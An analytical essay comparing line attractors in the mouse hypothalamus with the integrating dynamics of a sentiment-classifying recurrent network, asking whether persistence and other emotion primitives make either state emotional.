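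The total stopped growing after the third pulse. A leak makes each increase smaller than the last, but the fourth pulse should still have raised the peak by 0.30 units with a time constant of 50 seconds, or 0.55 units with one of 100 seconds, so the leak alone probably doesn't explain the plateau. Vinograd and colleagues conclude that the line covers a limited part of the state space, so the circuit can hold only a limited range of totals.

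The experimenters also moved the state along the line by stimulating neurons from the slow direction, then pushed it off the line by stimulating neurons from the fast direction. The state returned to its new position on the line, not its original one. A system with a single, quickly attracting resting point would have returned to the original position, so this is good evidence that many points along the line attract nearby states.

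The line attractor is only approximate. Activity drifts down it after each pulse, which fits a slow curve leading to a resting point, like the one Marraffa and colleagues found in a decision network.

These light pulses also solve a problem with the 2023 experiment, because they end at a known moment, whereas an intruder's scent remains after the intruder is removed. The neural activity continued for at least 20 seconds after a 2-second stimulus ended, so these neurons clearly meet the persistence criterion if "associated state variables" includes neural activity.

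The experiment shows that the circuit integrates its input and holds the result, but not that aggression persisted. The stimulation caused no obvious change in the mice's behaviour, and the mice were head-fixed, so they could not have attacked anything. The experiment also doesn't show that moving a mouse along the line makes it more aggressive, though other experiments offer some support for this. Nair and colleagues note that increasingly strong stimulation of Esr1 neurons as a group evokes sniffing, then mounting, then attack.

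### How the mouse circuit might hold its activity

To find out where the persistence comes from, Vinograd and colleagues activated single neurons and watched the others. Activating one neuron from the slow direction raised activity in many others from that direction but had little effect on neurons from the fast direction. By this measure, about 36 percent of the pairs they tested within the slow group were more strongly connected than any pair running from the slow group to the fast one.

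In mice with stronger connections of this kind, activity also decayed more slowly after they watched a fight (r² = 0.87 in eight mice). How fast activity rose did not correlate with connection strength. One explanation is that input from elsewhere drives the rise, while the circuit determines how long the activity lasts.

Feedback between neurons also held eye position in Seung's model, but it needed very fine tuning. The mouse circuit has to hold activity for longer, so fast connections would need even finer tuning. The model that Vinograd and colleagues used has the same formula for the time constant as the eye-position model, but it replaces the time constant of a single neuron with τₛ, the time for which the effect of one signal between neurons lasts. If τₛ is 0.1 seconds, which is typical of fast signals, a network time constant of at least 100 seconds requires λ, the largest eigenvalue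 of the connection weights, to be within 0.001 of 1. If τₛ is 20 seconds, λ only has to be within 0.2 of 1. In both cases λ must stay below 1 so that activity doesn't grow without limit.

In their simulations, networks with fast signals could not reproduce the observed time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds at any of the connection densities they tried. Networks with slow signals could, and adding strong, fast inhibition let them do so at the measured density of 36 percent as well. The simulations don't identify the slow signal, but neuropeptides are good candidates, since Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues eliminated the line attractor by disrupting the receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin (*A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*).

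### A line that comes and goes in female mice

In females, some Esr1 neurons in the same region control whether a mouse accepts a male. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, recorded from these neurons in 15 mice during mating. The longest time constant averaged 111 seconds and the second longest 24.5 seconds. The ratio of these averages gives a line attractor score of about 2.2.

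They tested the line attractor by using light to briefly inhibit neurons in the region in three freely behaving females. This pushed the neural state off the line, and it then returned to the nearest part of the line. The state returned from several positions, as predicted by a model fitted only to undisturbed periods. The sample is small, but the test complements the one in head-fixed males because the females were mating at the time.

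Liu and colleagues also checked whether their method had created the line. They trained recurrent neural networks to reproduce the recordings and found the same pattern of fixed points in them. This makes it less likely that the line is an artifact of the switching linear model. But they fitted both kinds of model to the same data, so an unmeasured input could still have produced the line in both.

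In another experiment, the researchers interrupted the stimulus. After a male had mated several times, they activated neurons in his brain that put him into a defensive state. He stopped all mating behaviour for one to five minutes, compared with natural pauses of about 14 seconds. The female's neural activity along the slow direction stayed high for minutes.

Here the researchers stopped the male's behaviour but left him in the cage, where the female could still see and smell him. His presence may have helped to maintain the activity, though smell alone probably doesn't explain it, because neurons held their activity for less time when the male was nearby in a perforated container. When Liu and colleagues fitted a simpler model that treated his sniffing, mounting and intromission as inputs, the time constant was more than 200 seconds, so the estimate depends a good deal on how a model handles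 input.

The circuit can hold a value for minutes and still clear it quickly. Its activity peaked just before the male ejaculated and fell immediately afterwards. With a time constant of 111 seconds, decay alone would have left about 91 percent of the activity after ten seconds, so some other input must have brought it down or the dynamics must have changed.

The line also appears and disappears with the female's hormonal cycle. In four mice followed for several days, the line attractor score averaged 1.9 on days when they were receptive to males and 0.05 on other days. On the unreceptive days, the longest time constant was less than 4 percent longer than the second longest. On those days, the state moved away briefly from a single resting point when the male sniffed or mounted the female, then returned to it. Removing the ovaries eliminated the line, and hormone treatment restored it.

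Within receptive periods, females with more activity along the slow direction spent more time accepting the male (r² = 0.62 across 50 trials with hormone-treated mice). The average activity of all the neurons didn't correlate with this time. When an unreceptive female was mated by the male anyway, activity along the slow direction hardly rose, so it doesn't simply track physical contact.

### Later work and open questions

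The same group extended the work to hunger in *A line attractor maintains aggressiveness during feeding in “hangry” mice* (2025). According to The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states*, moderately hungry mice attacked intruders sooner than well-fed ones. Their neural activity entered the line attractor faster and moved down it more slowly. In starving mice, aggression fell and the line attractor disappeared.

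Hunger changed the dynamics within individual mice, which adds to the evidence from the correlation across 14 mice. But hungry mice also fight differently, so differences in input could still account for part of the change.

Anderson was an investigator on all four of the earlier studies of line attractors in the hypothalamus. Researchers from other institutions have praised the work, and Juan Gallego of the Champalimaud Foundation told The Transmitter that such precise causal tests are rare. He doubted that the approach would work as well in the cortex, where individual neurons don't map so clearly onto directions in the state space. Praise doesn't replicate the findings, however, and a study by another laboratory with its own recordings would add more evidence than another success from Anderson's.

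Work from another group shows that lasting activity during aggression is not confined to the VMHvl. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025) recorded from the medial preoptic area of female mice that attack pups. Nair and colleagues had found no slow line in this area in males. Many neurons changed their activity when the aggression began, mostly by becoming less active, and the change lasted until the end of the test. This complicates the contrast between the two brain regions, although the study did not measure time constants in the same way, and the animals and the targets of their aggression were different.

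The group's claims have become somewhat more careful. The title of the 2023 paper says that a line attractor "encodes" an aggressive state, while Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) write in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* that the intensity and duration of such states "may be encoded" by approximate line attractors.

Anderson told The Transmitter that other neurons must extract information from the line attractor in mice, but that researchers still have to find them and work out what they do with it. In a sentiment network, by contrast, the readout weights show exactly how the stored total affects the answer.

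## Whether the sentiment network meets the persistence criterion

No published study seems to apply the persistence criterion to a sentiment network. The closest work is about large language models. Anthropic researchers reported that their model Claude has 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, which affect what it writes. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) found mixed evidence that these representations do what emotions do, because they change Claude's output but don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. How long a state lasts is a different question, so the comparison below is new and relies on measurements made for other purposes.

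Strictly, the criterion requires only that a state, or the behaviour it drives, outlast its stimulus. The mouse neurons also added up repeated pulses of light, their activity returned to the line after a push away from it, and one direction of activity decayed much more slowly than the others. A network that persists in the same way should do all of this too. Unless another network is named, the figures below are for the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

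### Outlasting the stimulus

The network receives a word for one step, and the word's effect along the slowest direction then decays with a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, or about 1,000 times as long as the input. In the male mice that Vinograd and colleagues studied, a light pulse lasted 2 seconds and the time constants were roughly 50 to 200 seconds, or 25 to 100 times as long.

The network has the higher ratio, but the ratio depends heavily on what counts as the stimulus:

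| Stimulus | Duration of stimulus | Time constant of the state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1 token | About 1,000 tokens | 1,000 |
| An average Yelp review | 175 tokens | About 1,000 tokens | 5.7 |
| A pulse of light (male mice) | 2 seconds | About 50 to 200 seconds | 25 to 100 |
| An encounter with a male intruder | About 5 minutes | About 100 seconds | 0.3 |

A ratio below 1 means only that the activity's time constant was shorter than the encounter, not that the activity stopped with the stimulus. The experimenters also chose the length of the light pulse. If a half-second pulse had moved the state just as far, the ratio would have been four times as high, with no change in the neurons. A word always lasts one step, the shortest possible input. So the network's larger ratio doesn't show that it has a better memory than the mouse.

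The time constants are also estimates, and researchers have observed the states persisting for less time than the ratios suggest. Both systems still clearly pass when the observed persistence is compared with the length of the input. In mice, activity stayed above its starting level for the 20 seconds between pulses, ten times the length of a pulse. In Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's GRU, a single word still affected the output after about 50 tokens, 50 times the length of the input.

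### Adding up repeated inputs

Suppose a network with a time constant of 1,000 tokens reads four equally positive words, 20 tokens apart. If each word adds 1 to the total, the peaks are 1.00, 1.98, 2.94 and 3.88. For the mouse, with a time constant of 100 seconds and pulses of light 20 seconds apart, the fourth peak would be only 3.04. The network comes closer to a true sum because the gap between words is 2% of its time constant, while the gap between pulses is 20% of the mouse's. With 200 tokens between words, the network's peaks would match the mouse's, but the four words would then span more than three average reviews.

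No one seems to have run this experiment on the network, so the evidence that it keeps a running total is indirect. Because Maheswaranathan and colleagues found similar input projections all along the line, the second "delicious" should count for about as much as the first. The GRU trained on the toy language gives more direct evidence, because its output was the running total.

The evidence for the mouse comes from an experiment, but the input was artificial. Vinograd and colleagues got similar results when they shortened the gap between pulses to 8 seconds, and stronger light produced more activity. When they left out the stimulated neurons and any others within 50 micrometres of them, the remaining neurons of the slow direction still added up the pulses.

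A study of female mice offers a closer parallel to the sentiment network, because meaningful events add up in both. Liu and colleagues fitted an integrator to the slow direction, with the male's sniffing, mounting and intromission as inputs, and it reproduced 88 percent of the variation in activity. The estimated input peaked after each contact with the male, much as a sentiment network's input peaks at words like "delicious".

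A negative word moves the sentiment network's state back along the line, so "awful" can cancel "delicious". In the mouse light experiments, by contrast, every pulse raised the activity, which fell only by decaying. The mouse circuit can also clear its activity quickly, as it does after ejaculation, but researchers haven't identified an input that subtracts a measured amount from the total. In the mouse experiments, the total reached a limit after the third pulse. The network's line must end somewhere too, at least in a GRU, whose units stay within a fixed range, but the 2019 study doesn't report how many positive words it takes to reach the end.

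The network passes this test as well, and within a review it probably adds more accurately than the mouse circuit does.

### Returning to the line

An irrelevant input should push the state off the line only briefly, and the state should then return to where it was. If it settled elsewhere on the line, the total would change.

The evidence for the sentiment network is weaker on the persistence criterion. Without input, the network's state nearly stops changing within a few steps, but that doesn't show where it stops.

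A test based on the state's speed can also miss a slow return. Along a direction with a time constant of 100 tokens, a displacement shrinks by only about 1 percent per step, so the state would seem almost still even when it was far from the line. The network has two such directions, and a displacement along either would still be 82 percent of its original size after 20 tokens.

The linear account does predict where the state should end up. A push p eventually leaves behind

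(ℓ₁ · p) r₁

where ℓ₁ and r₁ are the left and right eigenvectors for the slowest direction. The state therefore returns to its old position only if ℓ₁ · p is zero. Neutral words have input projections close to zero, so they should leave the total almost unchanged.

"Not" and "extremely" are better examples of a push because they move the state far off the line. In the GRU that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained on Yelp, the state returned within 5 to 10 steps. In their toy language, these words have no valence of their own, so a network that tracks the running total correctly has to return to about the same place.

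In mice, researchers tested this directly by using light to push the state off the line, and it returned in both males and females.

A similar experiment would be easy to run on a sentiment network. A researcher could stop the network halfway through a review, add a push p with ℓ₁ · p = 0, run the network on neutral words and compare its position with that of an undisturbed copy. The network probably meets the persistence criterion, but no one has confirmed this with such an experiment. It would take much of a review to return from a push along its second or third slowest direction.

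### One direction slower than the rest

The line attractor score that Nair and colleagues devised compares the two longest time constants. With rounded figures, the network's score is

log₂(1,000/100) ≈ 3.3

This is well above 1, the threshold in their methods section. They plotted the scores for aggression without printing the numbers, so the scores available for comparison come from female mice during mating:

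| System | Longest time constant | Second longest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment network | About 1,000 tokens | About 100 tokens | 3.3 |
| Female mice, from the averages for 15 animals | 111 seconds | 24.5 seconds | 2.2 |
| Four female mice, receptive days | Not given | Not given | 1.9 |
| The same four mice, other days | Not given | Not given | 0.05 |

The score's one advantage over the other measurements is that its units cancel, because it divides tokens by tokens or seconds by seconds. A score of 3.3 means that the slowest direction lasts ten times as long as the next, and a score of 1.9 means nearly four times as long.

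However, the numbers are only loosely comparable, because the network's longest time constant varies along the line from hundreds to thousands of tokens. If the second longest stayed at 100 tokens, a longest time constant of 300 would give a score of 1.6, and one of 3,000 would give 4.9. That range is wider than the gap between the network's score and that of the receptive mice.

The number of directions also affects the score. The network has one eigenvalue for each number in its hidden state, whereas the models of male mice during fights had seven or eight hidden variables and those in the light experiments had two. A small model can make one direction seem more exceptional than it is, because an extra direction that decays faster than the slowest one can lower the score but never raise it. If a two-variable model has time constants of 100 and 10 seconds, its score is 3.3. If the circuit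 also has a direction with a time constant of 50 seconds that the model left out, the true score is 1.

The choice of cases also affects the scores. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed the networks that performed best, and a network that solves the task well is more likely to have a slow direction. In the mouse study, the same animals scored close to zero on unreceptive days, when the state was absent. The equivalent comparison for the sentiment network would be the score of an untrained network, which the 2019 study doesn't report.

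The network therefore has a line attractor by the standard researchers apply to mice, but its higher score is not evidence that its attractor is stronger.

### Tokens and seconds

Every measurement of the network's memory is in tokens, while the mouse measurements are in seconds, and no fixed rate converts one into the other. At four words a second, about the pace of a person reading, 1,000 tokens would take a little over four minutes. A computer processing 10,000 tokens a second would take a tenth of a second, using a network with the same weights and eigenvalues.

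Counting the mouse's memory in steps doesn't make it comparable to the network's, because the number of steps depends on the camera's frame rate. Vinograd and colleagues recorded ten frames per second, so a time constant of 100 seconds is 1,000 frames. An update from one frame to the next would then have an eigenvalue of about 0.999, the same as the network's. At 30 frames per second, the same activity would have a time constant of 3,000 frames, and the eigenvalues would no longer match.

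A deeper difference is that the network's hidden state changes only when it reads a token. If the computer pauses after the word "delicious" and resumes a week later, the hidden state will be exactly the same. The trace has lasted a week by the clock, but only as stored data. A mouse can't pause like this because its neurons leak from one moment to the next and must keep working to maintain their activity.

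The right measure of the network's persistence is therefore the number of updates the trace survives, not clock time, because each update could erase it. The trace lasts a long time by this measure, since 84 percent of it remains after the 175 updates of an average review. The network's weights do preserve the trace, but its persistence can't be compared with the mouse's in absolute terms.

### What "no input" means

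Testing persistence requires ending the stimulus. For the network, "no input" means that the input vector is zero while the updates continue. The average of all the word vectors is almost exactly zero, so a run with zero input resembles reading an endless series of bland words. If no token arrived at all, the updates would stop and the state would stay exactly as it was.

In ordinary use, the network receives more words after each word, not a long run of zeros. In a gated network, these later words can add to the total, but they also change the gates, which control how much of the old state the network keeps. The time constant of 1,000 tokens comes from an analysis at zero input, so it doesn't establish how well a trace survives in real text. One could measure this by changing a single word near the start of a review, running the network on both versions, and tracking the difference between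 its states.

The mouse experiments didn't remove all input either. After the intruder left, its smell remained. During the light experiments, the other mice had gone and the head-fixed mouse was in complete darkness, but it could run on a cylinder, and its body kept sending signals to its brain. The measured decay also depended on what remained. When mice watched fights, the aggressive mouse stayed in the chamber after the first intruder had gone but not after the second, and activity seemed to fall faster the second time.

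Persistence is easier to test cleanly in the sentiment network than in an animal. A stimulus given to an animal can leave a smell that keeps affecting it after the stimulus is removed. The network receives the word "delicious" as input at a single step, so the word can affect later steps only through the hidden state.

### A fresh start for every review

The network starts each review from the same initial state, so the total from the previous review is lost. A word's trace therefore cannot outlast the review that contains it, however long the trace's time constant is.

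If the stimulus is a single word, its trace outlasts it by the rest of the review. If the stimulus is the whole review, the state does not outlast it in ordinary use. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's padding experiment suggests that it could, because their GRU was almost as accurate when 50 extra tokens followed each review.

The people who run the network reset its state between reviews, and the weights don't produce this reset. Without it, if a review that ended with a total of +10 were followed directly by another of average length, about 8.4 of the first total would remain at the end of the second. If the second review contributed −5, the total would be +3.4, and the network would classify a negative review as positive.

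A mouse carries its state from one encounter to the next in this way. Nair and colleagues found that after a second male arrived, the neural activity returned to nearly the same point on the line regardless of when in the trial the first male had gone. Mice do have something like a reset, such as the sudden fall in activity after ejaculation, but it comes from inside the animal or from what happens to it. In a classifier, carrying state from one input to the next would be a fault, so its users prevent it.

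### Known equations and fitted models

Researchers know the network's update rule exactly, but they have to estimate the mouse's from recordings, and the fitted models leave much of the activity unexplained. The models of female mice explained 64 percent of the variance on average. In the light experiments, Vinograd and colleagues only used models that explained at least 70 percent to choose neurons.

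The difference also affects what each time constant describes. When the input is zero, a slow direction in the network can come only from the network's own weights. In the mouse, a slow direction might come from the recorded neurons, a loop through another brain region, or a slowly changing input. The light experiments make a purely external cause unlikely, but they don't rule out a contribution from other regions.

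So the evidence that the system itself produces its persistence is stronger for the network than for the mouse. This makes the comparison less exact, but it isn't evidence that the network fails the criterion.

### Two readings of the criterion

In Anderson and Adolphs's wording, either the behaviour or an "associated state variable" may outlast the stimulus. In animals, either can persist without the other.

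Persistence is sometimes visible in behaviour. Anderson and Adolphs describe an experiment in which briefly activating certain neurons made flies continue their courtship song for minutes. Liu and colleagues found that female mice spent 62 percent of the time during mating bouts, and 23 percent of the time during the pauses between them, on social behaviour, although the male was nearby during the pauses.

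In other cases, only a hidden state persists. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* describes the lasting state that followed stimulation of aIPg neurons as "behaviorally latent". Stimulating another group, pC1d, also made the flies aggressive, but only during the stimulation, and left no such state behind. Watching the flies only during stimulation would not have revealed this difference.

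If a persistent state variable is enough, the sentiment network meets the criterion. A change in its total outlasts the word that caused it, persists through most of a typical review and affects the final classification. This persistence is measured in tokens rather than seconds, and only within a single review. Meeting the criterion also depends on a generous reading of "associated". Anderson and Adolphs were writing about variables such as heart rate and stress hormones, which accompany emotional behaviour. The network's total accompanies a classification, so someone who requires a link to emotional behaviour could reasonably say that the criterion doesn't apply.

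If the behaviour itself must persist, the network doesn't meet the criterion, because it gives one answer after the last word and then stops. One could apply the readout after every word and treat the running answer as behaviour. That answer would persist, but it is only the hidden state multiplied by fixed weights, so its persistence would add no evidence beyond the persistence of the state.

The light experiments on head-fixed mice wouldn't meet this stricter requirement either, because the pulses caused no obvious change in what the animals did. The best causal evidence of persistence in the mouse therefore supports the same reading of the criterion that the network satisfies. Researchers can, however, test the mouse's behaviour in other experiments, where stronger stimulation of these neurons makes that behaviour escalate, whereas a larger total in the classifier only increases the confidence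 of the same answer.

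## Whether persistence is enough to make a state emotional

A shopkeeper's written total of sales still includes each sale years later, though the sale itself took only a minute. The total therefore meets the persistence criterion better than the state of either the sentiment network or the mouse, yet nobody would call it emotional.

A system can add up its inputs and store the total without being emotional. Examples include a network that sorts news articles by topic and the brain circuit that keeps the eyes still. Nair and colleagues note that researchers have also found line attractors in brain regions involved in decision-making, spatial mapping and sensory discrimination, as well as one that tracks the history of rewards. A line attractor could store any of the many quantities that brains need to store.

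Programmers can also add persistence by hand. In *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026), simulated characters' emotions expire after a set time. In one test, an emotion lasts 40 steps, which the program calculates by multiplying 60 by 0.67 and rounding down. A programmer could make the emotion last longer by raising the 60.

### What the list of primitives is for

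Nobody proposed persistence as a test on its own, but the sources disagree about how much else a state needs to count as emotional.

Persistence distinguishes emotion states from reflexes, but not from memories or a held eye position, which also persist. Anderson and Adolphs allow for this. They write that emotion states may have evolved from combinations of older modules, some of which may also serve processes unrelated to emotion.

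In 2014, Anderson and Adolphs advised starting with behaviours that show "some or all" of the primitives. As a definition, this would include the shopkeeper's page, but it is more sensible as advice about where to look, because the next step is to find the internal state behind the behaviour and disturb it. In a later essay for the Simons Foundation, they call the list "still preliminary". A fly's response to a shadow overhead shows scalability, persistence and generalisation, and they think these three together justify treating the fly's internal state as more than a reflex.

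Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, ask for more than persistence. They want a list of features that separates emotions from other cognitive states, and they expect an emotion to have most of them. Their list extends the original five, adding, for example, that emotions involve an appraisal of the stimulus, engage the whole organism and interrupt what it was doing. They consider an emotion a functional state, which is a state defined by its causes and effects, and they treat the features as clues to those causes and effects rather than as the foundation of a theory.

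In a comment published with the article, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino calls the features "folk psychological platitudes" and doubts that one theory can cover both a brief, intense emotion that many species share and a long, mild one that depends on language. Adolphs and Andler answer that research has to start somewhere, and that one scheme can include both kinds of emotion because duration and intensity are matters of degree.

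The defence is fair, but the number of primitives a state needs to count as emotional ranges from "some" to "most". The sentiment network clearly has some, and whether it has most depends on the other four primitives.

### The other primitives, with the eye as a control

The eye-position circuit is a good control because nobody considers eye position an emotion. If the circuit and the network both pass a test, passing it can't be enough to make the network's state emotional.

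| Test | Eye-position circuit | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| The state comes in degrees | The eye turns a little or a lot | The total is slightly or strongly positive |
| Opposite states produce opposite outputs | Left and right | "Positive" and "negative" |
| Many stimuli can produce the same state | Different movements can end at the same position | Different words can produce the same total |
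| The state changes the response to other stimuli | Not in an ideal integrator, where a burst moves the eye equally far from any position | Hardly |
| One state has many effects | No, it sets eye position | No, it sets one answer |

In a stronger form of scalability, a change of degree produces a different behaviour. A two-class network's answer changes only when the total crosses zero. Above zero, a larger total only raises the probability of the same answer. The formula usually used to convert a total s into a probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives 73, 88 and 98 percent for totals of 1, 2 and 4.

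Aitken and colleagues' network for star ratings comes closer when a strong weight penalty reduces it to tracking a single total. As the network's state moves along its line, the predicted rating changes several times, much as a mouse goes from sniffing to mounting to attacking. A text classifier could therefore meet even the stronger form of scalability.

Anderson and Adolphs take their test for valence from Darwin, who thought that opposite emotions produce opposite behaviours. A male fly, for example, raises both wings to threaten a rival but extends one sideways to court a female. They note that the simplest opposite behaviours come from pairs of muscles that pull against each other. Eye muscles work in such pairs, so the eye circuit passes this test too.

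The network's two outputs are also opposites, but they describe the text. If a researcher swapped the labels and retrained the network to classify praise as "negative", it could keep the same line and the same responses to words, reverse the signs of its readout weights, and be just as accurate. In a mouse, however, swapping approach and withdrawal would probably lead to an early death.

*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) makes this difference a requirement for valence. A system's valuations must depend on its own persistence, meaning its continued existence rather than how long a trace lasts. Most current AI models fail this requirement because their valuations come from outside, from engineers, reward models or human preferences. The sentiment network fails for the same reason. The requirement may be too strict, since it seems to exclude the pleasure of listening to music,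 which contributes little to survival. But Adolphs and Andler aren't sure that the feeling of being moved by music is an emotion.

The mouse's line attractor doesn't clearly pass the valence test. It runs from low to high aggressiveness, not from one state to its opposite, and the line for mating involves mostly different neurons. It also isn't obvious whether aggression should count as positive or negative. *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links positive valence with approach and negative valence with avoidance, but has to make an exception for anger.

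### Whether earlier text colours later words

Generalisation requires that many stimuli can produce the same state. The network meets this requirement because "delicious" and "friendly" both add to the same total. A harder requirement is that the state should also affect responses to other stimuli, as when shaken honeybees respond pessimistically to an ambiguous smell.

The network will probably give a negative verdict on a review that begins with ten complaints and ends with a sentence that could go either way. That isn't enough to pass this half as well, because the verdict is about the whole review, so the complaints ought to count. The result would be equivalent to the bees' if the complaints changed how much the last sentence adds to the total.

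Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that input projections are similar all along the line attractor, which suggests that earlier text shifts the network's sentiment prediction without much changing the effect of later words.

An accurate integrator has to work this way. Compare a plain adder with a "moody" one, in which an ambiguous word adds 10 percent of whatever the total already is. After five ambiguous words, the results are:

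| Total before | Plain adder | Moody adder | What the words added in the moody adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +3 | +4.83 | +1.83 |
| −3 | −3 | −4.83 | −1.83 |

The moody adder treats the same five words as praise or criticism, depending on what came before. But each ambiguous word multiplies its total by 1.1, which acts like an eigenvalue above 1, so a long run of such words would make the total grow without limit. The more a system's total affects what it adds next, the less accurately it adds. A brain can avoid this conflict by letting the total bias a separate process that doesn't feed back into it, but the sentiment network has no such process.

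The published projections are averages over 100 words that are clearly positive, negative or neutral, so they leave out words like "cheap" and "rich", which can be praise or criticism. The projections of those words might change with position on the line even if the averages don't. Anyone with the trained network could check this by computing each word's projection at both ends of the line.

An emotion state is supposed to last and to affect how later input is processed. No state in the network does both. The state that lasts doesn't affect how the network processes later words. "Not" does, but only for a few words, and it works through fast directions.

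Animal experiments have a related problem. In the usual test, an animal learns to approach one cue for a reward and to stay away from another to avoid punishment. The experimenter then presents a cue halfway between them. An animal that stays away may have judged the cue bad, or it may have become less willing to approach anything. Knowing whether an emotion is positive or negative also isn't enough to predict the result, because fear and anger are both negative, but fearful people tend to judge pessimistically and angry people optimistically.

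### One total and one answer

The network lacks the last primitive, pleiotropy, because its total has only one effect. This is serious because Anderson and Adolphs base their "acid test" of a central state on pleiotropy. Under that test, disturbing the state should change many of its outputs together.

Their model case is the biological clock of the fruit fly. Mutations in the clock's own genes change the daily rhythm of many processes together, while a mutation that affects one of those processes directly changes only that one. They also describe a small group of fly neurons that meets a similar test for aggression. Activating or silencing these neurons raises or lowers several distinct aggressive behaviours at once.

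The sentiment network could easily have more outputs. A restaurant chain could use the same total to sort its reviews, alert a manager and choose the tone of a reply, and disturbing the total would change all three. The network would then technically pass the test, but these effects would help only the restaurant, whereas the many effects of fear help an animal to survive.

Experiments also haven't fully shown that the mouse's line attractor affects behaviour. Moving activity along it caused no obvious change in behaviour. Stimulating Esr1 neurons as a group does change behaviour, but that is a much less specific manipulation.

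### The valence of a text and the valence of a state

The main objection to calling the sentiment network emotional is that its total tracks how positive a text is without the network itself being in a good or bad state. In the same way, a person can know that a friend is miserable without being miserable.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines the same objection for large language models. Three recent studies claim that these models have functional versions of emotion, pleasure or welfare, meaning states that play the same role whether or not they are felt. Williams first sets "thin" conditions, which require an internal state that is positive or negative, has an intensity, occurs at a particular time, and responds to events in a regular way without anyone asking about it. The candidate states in all three studies meet these conditions.

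The sentiment network's total also meets the thin conditions, since it is positive or negative, large or small, and changes as the words arrive. That a network that only counts words can meet them supports Williams's view that they leave too many other explanations open. A state that meets them could be a preference, a belief about what is valuable, or a belief about someone else's feelings. The network's total is much closer to what psychologists call "semantic valence", stored knowledge that something is good or bad, than to "affective valence", the pleasant or unpleasant response itself.

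Williams then adds four "thick" conditions. One is the kind of bias that shaken honeybees show, which the three studies of language models didn't test for. The other three concern motivation, comparison and ownership.

Pleasure motivates an animal to seek more of something, and displeasure motivates it to seek less. The sentiment network can't cut a bad review short or select another good one. Ren and colleagues gave language models a way to end a conversation. The models tended to do so more often in the kinds of conversation they would rate as making them less happy, though the strength of the link varied a lot between models. Williams points out that a model might have learned that some topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the ratings and the exits.

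A programmer could make the sentiment network stop reading whenever its total fell below −10, perhaps to save computing time. The network would then abandon negative reviews and finish positive ones, but that would be no reason to think it disliked anything. A better test would be whether a system tries to change its own state and not only the situation, as a person does by taking a painkiller. None of the three studies tested this.

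Many theorists think that pleasure and displeasure give an animal a common scale for comparing unlike things, such as food and rest. The network puts good food and slow service on one scale, but it uses the scale to describe a restaurant, not to choose between options of its own. Williams treats even a working scale as weak evidence of pleasure or displeasure, because a calm chess player can follow the changing value of a position without feeling either.

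An actor's own pain belongs to the actor in a way that the pain of the character they play does not. Anthropic's study of emotion representations in Claude found that the model uses the same representations for itself, the user and fictional characters. The sentiment network doesn't represent whose emotion it is at all, and its total measures only the sentiment of the text.

A third study comes closer to a state of the model's own, because it concerns the model's performance rather than a count of words in someone else's review. Han and colleagues trained a small language model to walk through a maze in which one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty. They found a direction in its activity that tracked how well it was doing and that also responded to success and failure on mathematics problems. Pushing the model towards the "failure" end made it express doubt about its answers, retrace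 its reasoning and refuse more requests. But doing well isn't the same as feeling good, since people often feel anxious just as they get close to a goal.

The line between representing value and being in a valenced state is also less sharp than the objection assumes. Some philosophers hold that an unpleasant experience simply is a representation of something as bad. On their view, a network that only represents value could still be in a valenced state. But they mean a kind of representation more basic than a considered judgement, and many of them say that it motivates action by itself, whereas the network's total doesn't motivate any action.

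*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) proposes that evidence of emotion in a model would also require a state that tracks what happens to the model itself. Human writing contains relations between emotion concepts, so a model trained on it could inherit these relations without having emotions of its own. A low battery limits what a robot can do, whether or not the robot has words for the problem. By contrast, a sentiment network that reads "the battery died after an hour" registers a complaint about a product rather than a problem of its own.

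Zare cites the light experiments in mice as a precedent for disturbing a model's internal states, not as evidence that language models have line attractors. Zare considers talk of attractors mostly figurative for a language model without lasting memory, because a single pass through the model has no dynamics over time. The sentiment network literally has attractors, but the outcome has no consequences for the network itself.

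### The same ambiguity in mice

When activity climbs along the line attractor during a fight, it could likewise reflect the mouse's own aggressiveness or something the mouse has registered about the intruder.

Nair and colleagues offer two readings of the line attractor, which they say could both be true. In the first, position on the line represents the intensity of a motive state, which keeps the mouse ready to attack through the pauses in a fight. In the second, the line accumulates evidence for a decision, and the mouse switches from sniffing to mounting to attack as the total passes successive thresholds. Anderson and Adolphs had described the same two uses for neural integrators nine years earlier.

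Activity that stays high between attacks fits the first reading, since a mouse that has already decided to attack shouldn't need the evidence. But this isn't conclusive, because the mouse may have to decide again after every pause.

A harder problem is that the sex of the intruder explains more of the variation in these neurons' activity than any other factor. Male mice attack other males but not females, so it is hard to tell whether the activity in males reflects the intruder's sex or the mouse's readiness to fight. Nursing mothers, however, attack intruders of both sexes. In these mothers, a subset of the same type of neuron was strongly active during attacks on both males and females, but activity was low in females that weren't aggressive. This suggests that the neurons reflect the animal's readiness to fight. The evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from the summed activity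 of a group of cells in females and not from the line attractor in males.

The later experiments with hungry males and with females at different stages of their estrous cycle also suggest that the line attractor isn't simply a record of facts about the other mouse. Such a record shouldn't depend on the animal's own condition, but the line changed or disappeared with that condition even though the other mouse was much the same.

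This gives a test that the sentiment network fails. The network has nothing like hunger or a hormonal cycle, and once trained, it always produces the same total for the same review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe nearly all their networks as "simply counting" positive and negative words. Both of Nair and colleagues' readings are still open for the mouse, but only the evidence reading is plausible for the network.

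### Robots, functions and feelings

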